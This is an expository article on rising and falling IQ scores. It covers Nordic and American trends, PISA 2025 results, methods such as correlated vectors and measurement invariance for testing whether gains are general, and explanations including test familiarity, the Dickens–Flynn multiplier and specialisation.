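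In 2018 Flynn and the psychologist Michael Shayer reviewed recent IQ trends country by country. Conversable Economist's *The Flynn Effect (Rising IQ Scores Over Time) Reverses* (2019) quotes their estimate that scores in Nordic countries had been falling since 1995 at a rate of 6.85 points per thirty years, or about 2.3 points a decade. The thirty-year figure is a projection, since thirty years had not yet passed.

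Results outside the Nordic countries were much less uniform. Dutch preschoolers showed no change, high school students showed mild losses, and adults may have gained. German-speaking adults improved on verbal tests and declined on spatial ones. The evidence of a fall in France was weak because it came from two groups of 79 adults. In Britain, the losses were on tasks based on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's reasoning develops, and fewer children reached the highest level. Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig's *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (2023) found that performance on attention tests improved between 1990 and 2021.

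### Americans who lost ground on some tests and gained on one

Flynn and Shayer concluded that Americans were still gaining 0.3 points a year in 2014, the historic rate. But Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023), in *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, found that the average scores of American adults fell between 2006 and 2018. They used the results of 394,378 adults who took a free online personality test that included ability questions. Different people took it each year, so the study compares successive groups.

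Scores fell on matrix reasoning, verbal reasoning, and letter and number series, in which the test-taker works out what comes next. But between 2011 and 2018, scores generally rose on mental rotation, picturing how a three-dimensional object would look from another angle. The changes appeared in men and women and at all ages and levels of education, but the falls were steepest among 18- to 22-year-olds and people with less education.

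If a fall in one general capacity had been the only change, mental rotation scores should have fallen too. Something must have affected that skill separately, and the changes in the other skills may also have had their own causes.

The sample is also self-selected, a weakness that conscript data largely avoid. People who visited a personality website in 2018 may have differed from those who visited in 2006 in ways that their age and education don't reveal, and neither group had much reason to try hard on the ability questions. Dworak and colleagues point out that the recent American studies that still found gains tested children and teenagers. Children's scores may have been rising while adults' scores fell, but a change in who visited the website could also explain the difference.

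### School results and PISA 2025

In September 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the 2025 results of its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The round covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. OECD (2026) reports that average scores across OECD members had fallen since 2015 by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* adds that science scores fell by 7 points over the decade and that all three averages are the lowest so far. Students around this age typically gain about 20 points in a year of school.

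Half of the fall in reading came after 2022, while science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025. Mathematics scores fell by 9 points over those three years, after a 15-point drop between 2018 and 2022 that OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) calls a record. The decline began before the pandemic in many countries, and although the pandemic is a plausible cause of the recent losses, the length of school closures explains little of them. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020 and still lost about 21 points in reading, while Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and showed no significant change.

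Some countries improved a great deal over the decade. Türkiye gained 62 points in science, 35 in mathematics and 34 in reading, and Cambodia gained more in all three. In the United States, science rose by 4 points, while mathematics fell by 10 and reading by 7.

Students' behaviour during the reading test has also changed. Success rates fell fastest on questions about long texts. Between 2018 and 2022, they fell least on questions where students had to find a single piece of information. The share of students who rushed through the simple sentences at the start and got them wrong rose from almost 7 per cent in 2018 to 11 per cent in 2025. In most countries, students reported putting less effort into the test than before. The OECD thinks that faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the fall in scores, and that students may have become less able or less willing to concentrate on a demanding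 text. The test can't easily separate the two, so lower scores don't necessarily mean that students have lost the ability to concentrate.

Lower PISA scores today don't show that IQs have fallen. PISA measures how well students can use what they have learned in three subjects, so its results depend heavily on what schools teach and how often students attend. An IQ test covers a wider range of tasks, including some that schools rarely teach, such as copying block patterns. Kaufman found that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other, but average scores on the two can still diverge over time. In the 1960s and 1970s, American high school students' scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for college admissions, declined while Americans' IQ scores were rising.

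PISA provides some evidence that different skills share causes. The OECD reports that countries whose reading scores fell most also tended to have the largest drops in mathematics and science. But poor attendance or low effort could lower all three scores without any change in a general ability. Reading also directly affects mathematics and science scores, since students have to read the questions.

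### Is a whole generation less intelligent?

Newspapers and magazines have often turned these results into a claim about everyone. Reason, for example, titled its article on the Norwegian study *People Are Getting Dumber*. The study found that Norwegian men born in 1989 scored 2.9 points lower on average than those born in 1975, roughly the same as men born in 1962.

We can infer little about any particular person from a change of that size. If scores in both cohorts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a randomly chosen man born in 1989 would still outscore one born in 1975 about 45 per cent of the time. The effect is larger at the extremes. On the same assumption, the share of men scoring under 70 would rise from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent, so a small fall in the average could still matter to schools and armies.

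The clearest falls in IQ scores are among young men in a few Nordic countries. Results elsewhere are mixed, so the claim that scores are falling does not hold for a whole generation worldwide. In the American study, scores on one ability rose while others fell. Dworak did not want people to conclude from this that Americans were becoming less intelligent. "It could just be that they're getting worse at taking tests," she said in Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), or at these kinds of tests in particular.

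Even in Norway, the fall may reflect changes in certain skills more than in general intelligence. From the mid-1990s, conscripts' scores dropped sharply in arithmetic and vocabulary. One group of researchers attributed this to social and technological change, including reliance on digital tools for calculation, and to outdated words in the vocabulary test. A young man who doesn't recognise an old-fashioned word may reason just as well as his father did. If he is slow at mental arithmetic, he has lost a real skill, though perhaps one he seldom needs. A recent analysis of the Norwegian army's scores also suggests that changes in how the test works, and in which abilities people specialise in, may explain the trend better than a change in general intelligence.

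## Testing whether a score gain is a gain in general ability

Average IQ can rise by three points because people get slightly better at every subtest or much better at one or two. The total score is the same either way, so researchers have to compare each subtest's gain with its g loading to find out whether general ability has changed.

Suppose a test has three subtests, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If general ability rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes, the score on each subtest should rise by half that subtest's loading. The table compares those gains with invented results, all in standard deviations.

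| Subtest's g loading | Gain if general ability rises by 0.5 | Observed gain | Rise in general ability that would produce the observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| *Average* | 0.30 | 0.33 | |

No single rise in general ability could have produced the observed gains. The first subtest's gain would require a rise of an eighth of a standard deviation, and the last subtest's would require a rise fourteen times as large. The two average gains are close, however, so anyone who saw only the total score might think general ability had risen by about half a standard deviation.

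Real results are rarely this lopsided, and they contain sampling error, so researchers need a formal way to judge them. Most have used either a correlation devised by Arthur Jensen or a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether scores from two periods are comparable.

### Correlating the gains with the loadings

In Jensen's method of correlated vectors, the researcher calculates the correlation between two lists of numbers (vectors), the subtests' loadings and their gains. Each subtest is one data point, however many people took it. Psychologists call a positive correlation a Jensen effect. It means that subtests more closely tied to the general factor tended to gain more. In the table, the loadings correlate at +1 with the predicted gains and at −0.93 with the observed gains.

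In 1999 the psychologist J. P. Rushton argued that the rise in IQ scores was not a Jensen effect. Consistent with this, *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands* (te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, 2007) found small to modest negative correlations in two test batteries with large samples. Their meta-analysis, *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), covered all the studies that used at least seven subtests and reported the correlation. Only five papers qualified, with 11 data points and 16,663 people in total. After the usual corrections for statistical flaws in the studies, the correlation was −0.38.

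On average, then, subtests with higher loadings gained somewhat less. But squaring the correlation of −0.38 gives 0.14, so the loadings, which reflect how well each subtest measures the general factor, account for only about a seventh of the variance in gains.

Colom, Juan-Espinosa and García (2001), in *The secular increase in test scores is a "Jensen effect"*, had earlier accepted Rushton's result for crystallised tests but reached the opposite conclusion for fluid ones. They compared two successive Spanish standardisations of the Differential Aptitude Tests, a battery often used in schools, and found that the gains correlated positively with loadings on a fluid general factor. Colom and García-López (2002), in *Secular Gains in Fluid Intelligence*, also thought the method gave clear results only for crystallised batteries.

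The choice of battery can matter because a subtest's loading depends partly on the other subtests. In a battery made up mainly of vocabulary and general knowledge, those subtests tend to have the highest loadings, and their scores have risen slowly. In a battery made up mainly of reasoning problems, the reasoning subtests tend to have the highest loadings, and their scores have risen fast. The same score gains could therefore correlate negatively with loadings in one battery and positively in another. The 2013 meta-analysis found no sign that the result varied with the kind of study, but with only 11 data points, such variation would have been hard to detect.

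The three invented subtests show another weakness of the method. Suppose general ability rises by 0.5, and people also get much better at the kind of puzzle in the third subtest, which adds another 0.5 to the gain on that subtest. The gains are now 0.40, 0.30 and 0.70, and their correlation with the loadings is −0.72. So a negative correlation doesn't prove that general ability didn't rise, because something else may have raised scores on the subtests with low loadings.

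The method can also err in the other direction, by making a gain look entirely general when only part of it is. Gains of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 correlate perfectly with the loadings, but a rise in general ability alone would have made the first gain twice as large as the last. Perhaps general ability rose by 0.5 and familiarity with tests added 0.3 to every subtest. The correlation can't show that extra 0.3, because adding the same amount to every gain leaves a correlation unchanged. It also can't show how much general ability rose, since gains a tenth as large would give the same result.

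A correlation across only a few subtests can also be large by chance. With ten subtests and no real relationship between loadings and gains, it will fall beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. Testing another 10,000 people would estimate each gain more precisely, but the correlation would still be calculated from only ten subtests.

As another short cut, some researchers track the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among subtests. If scores rise while these correlations stay as strong as before, the researchers infer that general ability has risen. But as Flynn pointed out, correlations don't show what happened to the averages. Giangrande and colleagues add that the strength of the correlations also depends on the subtests' loadings and error.

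### Checking whether the test still works the same way

Measurement invariance starts from an equation for each subtest:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Ability is a person's position on the factor that the test measures, in standard deviations from the earlier generation's average. The intercept is the expected score of someone at that average. The loading is the number of points that each extra standard deviation of ability adds. If the scores are also in standard deviations, this is the ordinary g loading. The error is everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only this subtest requires.

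Suppose the equation for scores on a word test in 1960 was 20 + 4 × ability + error. By 2000 some of the words have dropped out of use, and people with the average ability of 1960 score 17. The intercept has fallen by three points, but ability hasn't changed. A researcher who assumed the test still worked the same way would conclude that ability had fallen by three-quarters of a standard deviation.

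To check for this, researchers fit the equations to both generations at once, a technique called multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. There are four levels, each requiring one more feature to be the same in both generations. If the model then fits the data clearly worse, the test fails at that level.

1. Same structure: the same subtests depend on the same factors. A word test that measured vocabulary in 1960 but mainly reading speed in 2000 would fail here.
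2. Equal loadings: an extra standard deviation of ability adds the same number of points. If the word test's loading fell from 4 to 2 and its intercept stayed at 20, someone one standard deviation above average would score 22 instead of 24, while someone one standard deviation below would score 18 instead of 16. Able people would seem to have got worse and less able people to have got better.
3. Equal intercepts: people with the same average ability get the same score. Once the loadings and intercepts are equal, only a change in ability can change a subtest's average, apart from sampling error.
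4. Equal error variances: scores scatter equally widely around the score that ability predicts. If a publisher halved the number of questions and doubled the points for each, the average would stay the same, but luck would matter more.

Comparing averages depends above all on equal intercepts, yet many studies that claim to test for invariance have skipped that level.

The invented gains don't fit a model with equal intercepts, in which one change in general ability has to account for all three gains. The best least-squares fit is a rise of 0.41, which predicts gains of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.17, but the invented gains are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70.

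A researcher could let the third subtest's intercept change while holding the other two equal across generations, which psychologists call partial invariance. The best estimate of the rise in general ability is then 0.20, half the earlier estimate. A rise of that size predicts gains of 0.16 and 0.12 on the first two subtests. With 200 people in each generation, the standard error of each gain is about 0.1, so chance could easily explain the remaining mismatch between predicted and observed gains. The new estimate depends on assuming that the first two subtests still work as they did.

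Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because there are three observed gains but four unknowns: the general change and a specific change for each subtest. The same three gains could come from a general rise of 0.5 together with specific changes of −0.30, −0.10 and +0.50, or from no general rise and specific changes of +0.10, +0.20 and +0.70. Adding subtests doesn't remove the problem, because each one adds another unknown.

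More subtests make some answers easier to believe. If nine subtests out of ten gained in proportion to their loadings, few people would doubt that something general had risen and that the tenth was an exception. Even then, the gains could come from Thomson's many small elements rising together, which would produce the same pattern of scores as a rise in one capacity.

We also can't tell from a changed intercept what caused the change. Some words may have become old-fashioned, people may have learned to guess instead of leaving blanks, or they may have gotten better at a skill that only one subtest requires. Statisticians call all of these measurement bias, because people with the same general ability now get different scores than before. The word "bias" can mislead, because someone who has become better at matrix problems really can solve more of them, even if they haven't improved at anything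 else.

### Invariance in the Netherlands, Estonia and Denmark

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this check to five sets of results. Three were new sets of Dutch scores: adults' scores on the Wechsler test (1967 to 1999), scores on the Differential Aptitude Tests (1984 to 1995), and scores on a children's test called the RAKIT (1982 to 1993). The other two came from published studies, one Estonian and one by the Danish researchers Teasdale and Owen.

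Wicherts and colleagues concluded that measurement invariance between generations was "untenable". On some subtests, but not all, they found uniform bias, which is a change in the equation's intercept. This means that people at every level of ability scored higher, or lower, than their ability predicted, and by the same amount.

If invariance had held, researchers could have attributed the gains to the abilities the tests were meant to measure, including broad ones such as fluid reasoning. Since it failed, changes in general ability and these broad abilities can't account for all of the gains. But the uniform bias did not affect every subtest, so some comparisons across generations may still be sound.

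### The Norwegian conscripts again

The Norwegian army's test suits this question unusually well because the army revised it so little. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, analysed scores on its three parts: figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* reports that the mathematical part changed somewhat over the years while the other two hardly changed, so Nordmo and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the test as unchanged since 1954.

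Average scores rose until 1993, about when men born in 1975 reached call-up age, and then fell. Nordmo and colleagues found that most of the rise was in matrix scores, while most of the fall was in word and number scores. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary from the intelligence-testing company RiotIQ, adds that matrix scores held steady after the peak and that mathematics scores ended up lower than in 1957.

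Nordmo and colleagues attribute neither the rise nor the fall in scores to the general factor. The blogger Cremieux reports in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the loadings varied over the years, and that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers required equal intercepts.

These results are compatible with Bratsberg and Rogeberg's finding that younger brothers began to do worse than older ones. Bratsberg and Rogeberg could tell from the brothers' total scores that the cause was environmental, but not which abilities it affected. If the fall came from the tests of words and numbers, the cause may be quite narrow. RiotIQ reports that, besides the outdated words in the vocabulary test, Nordmo and colleagues suspect a shift in Norwegian schools from calculating by hand towards understanding concepts.

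The averages alone don't rule out a general decline, because there are only three subtests. If general ability fell a little after 1993 while young men kept improving at matrices in particular, their matrix scores would hold steady and their word and number scores would fall, which is what happened. Nordmo and colleagues' explanation is simpler, and the known changes in vocabulary and schooling make it plausible.

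Cremieux goes much further than the evidence allows in claiming that, after correction for changes in how people understand the tests, there are "no changes in intelligence" left and the population has hardly changed beyond what demographic shifts would predict. Failed invariance can't establish that. If your bathroom scales have drifted over ten years, two readings can't show whether your weight changed. RiotIQ concludes more carefully that we can't tell from the scores whether young adults in 1993 were smarter than their parents' or their children's generation.

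Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a fall in fluid scores among German secondary school students on a measure that did pass the check for measurement invariance. Their result is better evidence of a real loss of ability than a comparison without that check would be. However, it concerns reasoning with figures, which could decline without a fall in general ability.

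Researchers often can't run the check because they don't have people's answers to the separate questions. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* used survey data on 128,610 adults, mostly aged 50 and over, in 22 countries between 2005 and 2022. Scores rose on every task, by 0.9 to 4.0 IQ points a decade. The tasks included recalling a list of ten words, naming as many animals as possible in a minute, and simple calculations. The researchers could test invariance on only one task, repeatedly subtracting seven from 100. They reasonably expected bias to be a smaller problem for recall, fluency and numbers than for verbal tests, but they also cite evidence that undetected changes in the questions can distort the size of a trend and even reverse its direction.

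### American children on eleven subtests

In the most detailed recent study, Giangrande and colleagues analysed the scores of 1,187 twins from the Louisville Twin Study in Kentucky, which tested children at ages 7, 8, 9, 12 and 15 between 1957 and 1999. Eighty-seven per cent of the twins took the test at two or more ages. Because the study used three successive versions of the WISC, the researchers could use both of the usual methods, comparing children born at different times and comparing older versions of the test with newer ones, whose norms are more demanding.

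Both methods showed a rise in IQ, which was 3.05 points a decade by year of birth. But they gave different results for which abilities had risen most. By year of birth, verbal IQ rose slightly more (3.12 points a decade) than performance IQ (2.93), which is based mainly on visual and hands-on tasks. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. By test version, performance IQ rose more than verbal IQ at four of the five ages.

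A new version of a test may have new questions as well as new norms, which can make scores harder to compare across versions. On Digit Span at ages 12 and 15, and on Picture Completion at age 15, children scored higher on newer versions when they should have scored lower. Giangrande and colleagues suggest that the newer questions may have been easier, or that the publisher hadn't fully adjusted the norms.

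To separate general from specific gains, they put all 11 subtests into one model with a single general factor. Year of birth can affect a subtest's score both through the general factor and directly. If the direct effect is zero, the subtest's gain is exactly what its loading on the general factor predicts. Statisticians call this a MIMIC model ("multiple indicators, multiple causes"), and Nordmo and colleagues also used one.

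The general factor rose by 3.1 IQ points a decade. But on eight of the 11 subtests, the Flynn effect was out of proportion to the subtest's loading on that factor. The table shows the results by year of birth, converted to IQ points a decade. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Giangrande and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Subtest | Gain when analysed alone | Difference from the gain its loading predicts |
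|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5.20* | +3.25* |
| Picture Arrangement | 4.45* | +3.20* |
| Picture Completion | −0.75 | +1.15* |
| Block Design | 2.65* | +1.05 |
| Comprehension | 5.00* | +0.75 |
| Digit Span | 1.40 | +0.55 |
| Arithmetic | 1.65 | −0.45 |
| Object Assembly | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Similarities | 3.60* | −1.10* |
| Information | 2.00 | −1.90* |
| Vocabulary | 1.05 | −3.25* |

Six subtests have an asterisk in the last column. Two more, Block Design and Digit Span, departed from the prediction when the researchers compared test versions, which makes eight in total. Only Comprehension, Arithmetic and Object Assembly showed no clear departure in either comparison.

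Visual subtests tended to gain more than their loadings predicted, and verbal ones less. Children improved most on Coding, in which they copy symbols according to a key as fast as they can. They also improved a lot on Picture Arrangement, in which they put pictures in order to tell a story. Scores on Similarities rose by 3.6 points a decade, which was still less than its loading predicted.

These figures come from a model that fitted poorly on some measures. Its comparative fit index was about 0.62, while researchers usually look for at least 0.95. Its root mean square error of approximation was 0.065, only slightly over the usual limit of 0.06. Giangrande and colleagues warn that these cutoffs are rough guides for a model this complex. They also think using a single factor probably made the fit worse, because WISC subtests form verbal and performance groups as well as sharing a general factor.

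The results for Picture Completion, in which the child spots what is missing from a drawing, call for some caution. Scores didn't rise when the subtest was analysed alone, but in the joint model they rose by more than its loading predicts. These results are hard to reconcile, since a rise in the general factor should come with a gain on every subtest with a positive loading.

The researchers also tested the subtests one at a time, each time assuming that the other ten had gained in proportion to their loadings. The differences in the last column are therefore relative to the other subtests, and they nearly cancel out, averaging 0.2 points. The general gain of 3.1 points, like the rise of 0.41 in the invented example, is the single number that best summarises a set of uneven gains. It is not a separate gain to which each subtest's specific gain or loss was added.

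Giangrande and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed measurement invariance across generations and did not test it. Their sample was about 90 per cent White, although the city was considerably more diverse. The data end in 1999, so they can't show whether the gains continued.

### How far the findings conflict

Almost all these studies found that the gains were uneven and that the loadings don't predict the unevenness. Giangrande and colleagues cite nine earlier studies that support this conclusion and two that don't. The two are the Spanish study by Colom and colleagues and a study of tests given to Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Even a positive correlation like the Spanish one doesn't show that the gains were strictly proportional to the loadings. A rise in one general capacity therefore can't fully explain the Flynn effect.

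The studies disagree about whether general ability rose. Giangrande and colleagues estimate that it rose by 3.1 points a decade, while Nordmo and colleagues attribute none of the Norwegian trend to general ability. Both could be right, since American children may have changed in ways that Norwegian conscripts did not, and the 11-subtest battery the children took covers abilities that the Norwegian army's three tests leave out.

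But part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers describe similar results. In a MIMIC model, a direct effect of birth year on a subtest is an unequal intercept, meaning that children with the same general ability get different scores depending on when they were born. So although Giangrande and colleagues assumed invariance in the model as a whole, their eight disproportionate subtests suggest that the WISC would have failed the same check as the Norwegian test. They report the best-fitting general rise despite the unevenness, whereas Nordmo and colleagues treat the unevenness as a reason not to infer a general rise.

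The choice between these depends on which specific changes seem believable. If general ability did not rise in Louisville, something else must have raised scores on Coding, Comprehension, Picture Arrangement, Similarities and Block Design, which are rather different tasks. There could be several causes, or one, such as better schooling, that helped with all five. If general ability rose by three points a decade, something must have held back scores on Vocabulary and Object Assembly, which showed no significant gain by year of birth. With a smaller general rise, both kinds of specific effect could be smaller. The case for a general rise is weaker in Norway, because matrices account for most of the gain and two of the three subtests later fell.

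## Which abilities changed, and whether gains outside the general factor matter

In Louisville, children's scores rose by about five IQ points a decade on copying symbols and about one on vocabulary. A rise in general ability can't explain this gap, so some researchers have looked for particular skills and habits of thought that became more common during the century.

Flynn thought people had learned to see the world through "scientific spectacles", meaning that they had got used to sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about situations they had never met. When asked on the Similarities subtest how dogs and rabbits are alike, a child today says that both are mammals and gets full marks. Flynn suggests that a child in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which earns no points even though it was the more useful fact to a farming family.

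Flynn illustrated reasoning about imagined situations with interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had only seen black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. He may have been able to draw the conclusion, but he saw no point in reasoning from something he couldn't check.

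Flynn and the economist William Dickens (2001) write in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* that after 1950, American and British gains were small or absent on tests close to school reading and arithmetic, but huge on tests of on-the-spot problem-solving. They suggest, very tentatively, that post-war affluence caused this pattern. In their account, families got smaller and took children's questions more seriously, jobs called for more initiative, and people had more energy for demanding leisure such as chess or video games.

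### Learning to solve matrix puzzles

Flynn's account easily fits the gains on Similarities, because a child has to know what a mammal is. Raven's matrices are harder to explain, because they contain only shapes and psychologists once thought them "culture-free", yet they show the largest gains. In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, Fox and Mitchum (2013) proposed how a habit of thought could raise scores on the matrices too.

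Two letter puzzles show the idea. In the first, AB is to CD as AB is to C and a blank, which you can fill with D by copying. In the second, ABC is to CAB as DAD is to BB and a blank. The answer is A, because every letter in each half of the puzzle then appears exactly twice. This rule is simple, but the letter A doesn't look like half of a pair, so you have to give up your first reading of the puzzle and look for a more abstract one.

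Fox and Mitchum sorted the rules in the 36 items of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices into three levels. At the lowest level, the parts that go together look alike and sit in the same place in each row or column. At the highest level, they differ in both appearance and position. Fox and Mitchum also counted the rules in each item, because having several rules also makes an item harder.

They then compared how often two groups had solved each item. The first was 2,256 young people tested in Britain around 1961, mostly air force recruits and applicants for telephone engineering jobs. The second was 1,611 students born around 1990 in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa. The 1961 group had done well for its time, so the overall success rates were close, at 60 and 63 per cent. Fox and Mitchum could therefore see which items had become easier for people with similar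 totals.

In both groups, items were harder if they had more rules or if their matching parts looked less alike. But the later group's advantage was mainly on items whose matching parts looked different. After allowing for the number of rules, how different an item's matching parts looked correlated at 0.60 with the rise in its success rate. The number of rules correlated with the rise at only −0.10, which could easily be chance. If people had simply become better at hard problems, items with many rules should have become easier too.

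The groups differed in country, sex and occupation as well as birth year, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of birth year. But the same pattern appeared when Fox and Mitchum compared each of the five modern samples separately with the 1961 group.

They also gave the test to 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19, and examined the wrong answers. Some wrong answers follow one of an item's rules but break another, so they show how much of the item the person had worked out. Older people had worked out more rules than younger people with the same total score. A total of 20 therefore meant something different in the two groups, which is a failure of measurement invariance with a plausible psychological cause. Ageing might also explain this difference, but it can't explain why the 1961 group, who were young when they took the test, had trouble with the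 same kind of item.

### Guessing and familiarity with tests

People may also have become more willing to guess. A matrix item on this test has eight possible answers, so someone who used to leave eight items blank would gain one point on average by guessing at all of them. They would gain more if they could rule out some options. But guessing can't explain the gains on Similarities, Block Design or Coding, which don't offer a list of answers.

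Familiarity with tests is a broader explanation, and Neisser thought it surely played some role. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) compare the Flynn effect to the gain from retaking a test. Scores on Raven's matrices rise a lot on a second attempt, as they have between generations. They ranked 14 tests by how well a person could do by finding a few rules and reusing them. Tests that depended more on rules tended to show larger Flynn effects, with a correlation of about 0.60.

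With only 14 tests, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.86. The New Republic's *Rising IQ Scores Don't Mean Greater Intelligence* adds that deciding how much a test depends on rules was the most subjective part of the work. Familiarity also can't easily explain the earliest gains. Flynn and Dickens cite indirect evidence that scores were already rising among Britons born in the 1870s, who grew up before IQ tests existed.

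### How small advantages multiply

These explanations don't solve an older puzzle. Studies of twins and other relatives suggest that genes account for about 75 per cent of the differences in adult IQ. If environment accounts for the other 25 per cent, one standard deviation of environmental advantage is worth 7.5 points, half the 15-point standard deviation of IQ. For scores to rise by 20 points, the average environment would have to improve by 2.7 standard deviations, to a level that only about one person in 260 had a generation earlier. Gains that large therefore seem impossible, even though they happened.

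Dickens and Flynn's solution is that ability and environment reinforce each other, which they illustrate with basketball. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game more, plays more and gets better, and may then make the school team and receive coaching. A small inborn advantage thus becomes a large difference in skill. Twins raised apart would both go through this process, so a twin study would attribute the effects of practice and coaching to their genes.

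Here is a simplified version of the model with invented numbers. Each year,

ability = inborn advantage + this year's outside influences + 0.75 × last year's ability

The last term represents the feedback loop, in which able people end up in more demanding surroundings. Someone with an inborn advantage of 1 unit is 1 unit ahead in the first year, 1.75 in the second, 2.31 in the third and eventually 4. An inspiring teacher who stays for one year also adds 1 unit, but the benefit shrinks to 0.75 the next year, 0.56 the year after, and so on.

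Suppose that inborn advantages and each year's outside influences vary equally from person to person, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Because inborn advantages last and outside influences come and go, genes account for 88 per cent of the differences in ability, and the environment seems to matter little. Now suppose that more demanding jobs permanently improve everyone's outside influences by 1 unit. Because this change also lasts, average ability rises by 4 units, or about 14 IQ points in this example. The earlier calculation would imply that the environment had improved by 2.6 standard deviations, when it had improved by only one.

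Other people are also part of the environment. When some basketball players learn to shoot with either hand, their opponents have to improve too, and the standard rises again. Dickens and Flynn call this the social multiplier. If each person's ability also gains 0.1 times last year's average for the whole society, the same lasting improvement raises everyone's ability by 6.7 units, or about 23 points. One person who got the improvement alone would still gain only 4 units.

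The model shows that large environmental gains are compatible with high heritability. It doesn't identify what started the gains, and critics have objected to this and other points. In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, Dickens (2009) answers each objection. One is that the social multiplier can't tell us whether IQ will rise or fall. Dickens replies that the direction depends on the initial change. The same loop could therefore turn a small deterioration into a larger fall, which may be relevant to Norway, although nobody has shown that it happened there.

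Dickens thinks the critics' best argument is that height, head size and short-sightedness increased over the same period as IQ, which suggests a common cause. One candidate is heterosis, a genetic benefit that children may get when their parents come from populations that used to marry only among themselves. Dickens replies that Americans stopped getting taller around 1952 while their IQ scores kept rising. In Norway, height increased mostly among tall people, while scores rose mostly among low scorers. Heterosis also can't explain why scores rose between Norwegian brothers, who have the same parents.

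### Why real gains can be uneven

In *What is g?*, Dickens (2007) extends the model to several abilities. People who are good at any one of them tend to get into demanding surroundings, such as a selective college, where they practise all the others. Abilities that started out unrelated then become correlated, and a general factor appears without any common cause in the brain. This resembles mutualism, except that one ability helps another by changing a person's surroundings.

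In this model, the abilities that demanding activities use most also have the highest g loadings. Suppose each daily hour of such activity adds three points to reasoning, two to vocabulary and one to memory. Ignoring feedback, two extra hours a day would add six, four and two points, so abilities with higher g loadings would gain more. Now suppose people stay at four hours a day, but the activity changes so that each hour adds two points to memory instead of one. Memory would gain four points and the other abilities would stay the same.

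Both kinds of change probably happened during the twentieth century, so Dickens sees no reason to expect gains to follow the loadings closely. He imagines basketball games becoming twice as long, with substituted players not allowed to return. Players would train for endurance, which would improve far more than their passing or shooting. They would still be better basketball players, at least under the new rules.

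### Have people become more specialised?

If modern life rewards specialists, each person's abilities may have become more uneven. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a decathlete who starts training mainly for one event. The total score rises at first, but gains in that event shrink while results in the others get worse, and eventually the total falls. Specialisation could explain in the same way why IQ scores rose and then stalled.

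Correlations between abilities weaken only if different people specialise in different things. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.50. Half the population practises the first test at the expense of the second, gaining 0.3 standard deviations on the first and losing 0.3 on the second. The other half does the reverse. The averages stay the same, but the correlation drops to 0.38. If everyone practised the first test and their scores changed by the same amounts, the correlation would stay at 0.50.

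The best evidence for specialisation comes from Vienna. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) compared 1,267 people in two representative German-speaking samples tested between 2005 and 2024, using six subtests that passed the check for measurement invariance. The share of variance that a single factor explained fell by 3.7 to 6.6 percentage points, while scores on all six subtests rose by 0.18 to 1.24 standard deviations.

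Specialisation is only one possible reason for the weaker correlations. Low scorers gained the most, so the spread of ability narrowed, and that alone can weaken correlations. If half of the variance on each of two tests comes from a shared ability, the tests correlate at 0.50. If people's differences in that ability then shrink by a fifth and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to 0.39, almost the same as in the specialisation example. The Vienna researchers also suggest that a weaker positive manifold helps to explain falling scores elsewhere. That would require losses in neglected abilities, but none of their own six subtests showed a loss.

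Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues found no such weakening in 204 Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016. Up to 2007, scores rose on all 12 subtests, though some of the gains could have been due to chance. On the three subtests that the air force used throughout, scores for digit span and verbal fluency rose, while those for verbal analogies fell by three points a decade. The strength of the general factor showed no consistent trend, and neither did the gap between each person's best and worst subtests.

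This is weak evidence against specialisation. The air force accepted only candidates with high overall scores, so those it accepted differed less from one another than most people do, and they may already have been specialists. A decline of a few percentage points would also be very hard to detect among 204 people spread over 25 years.

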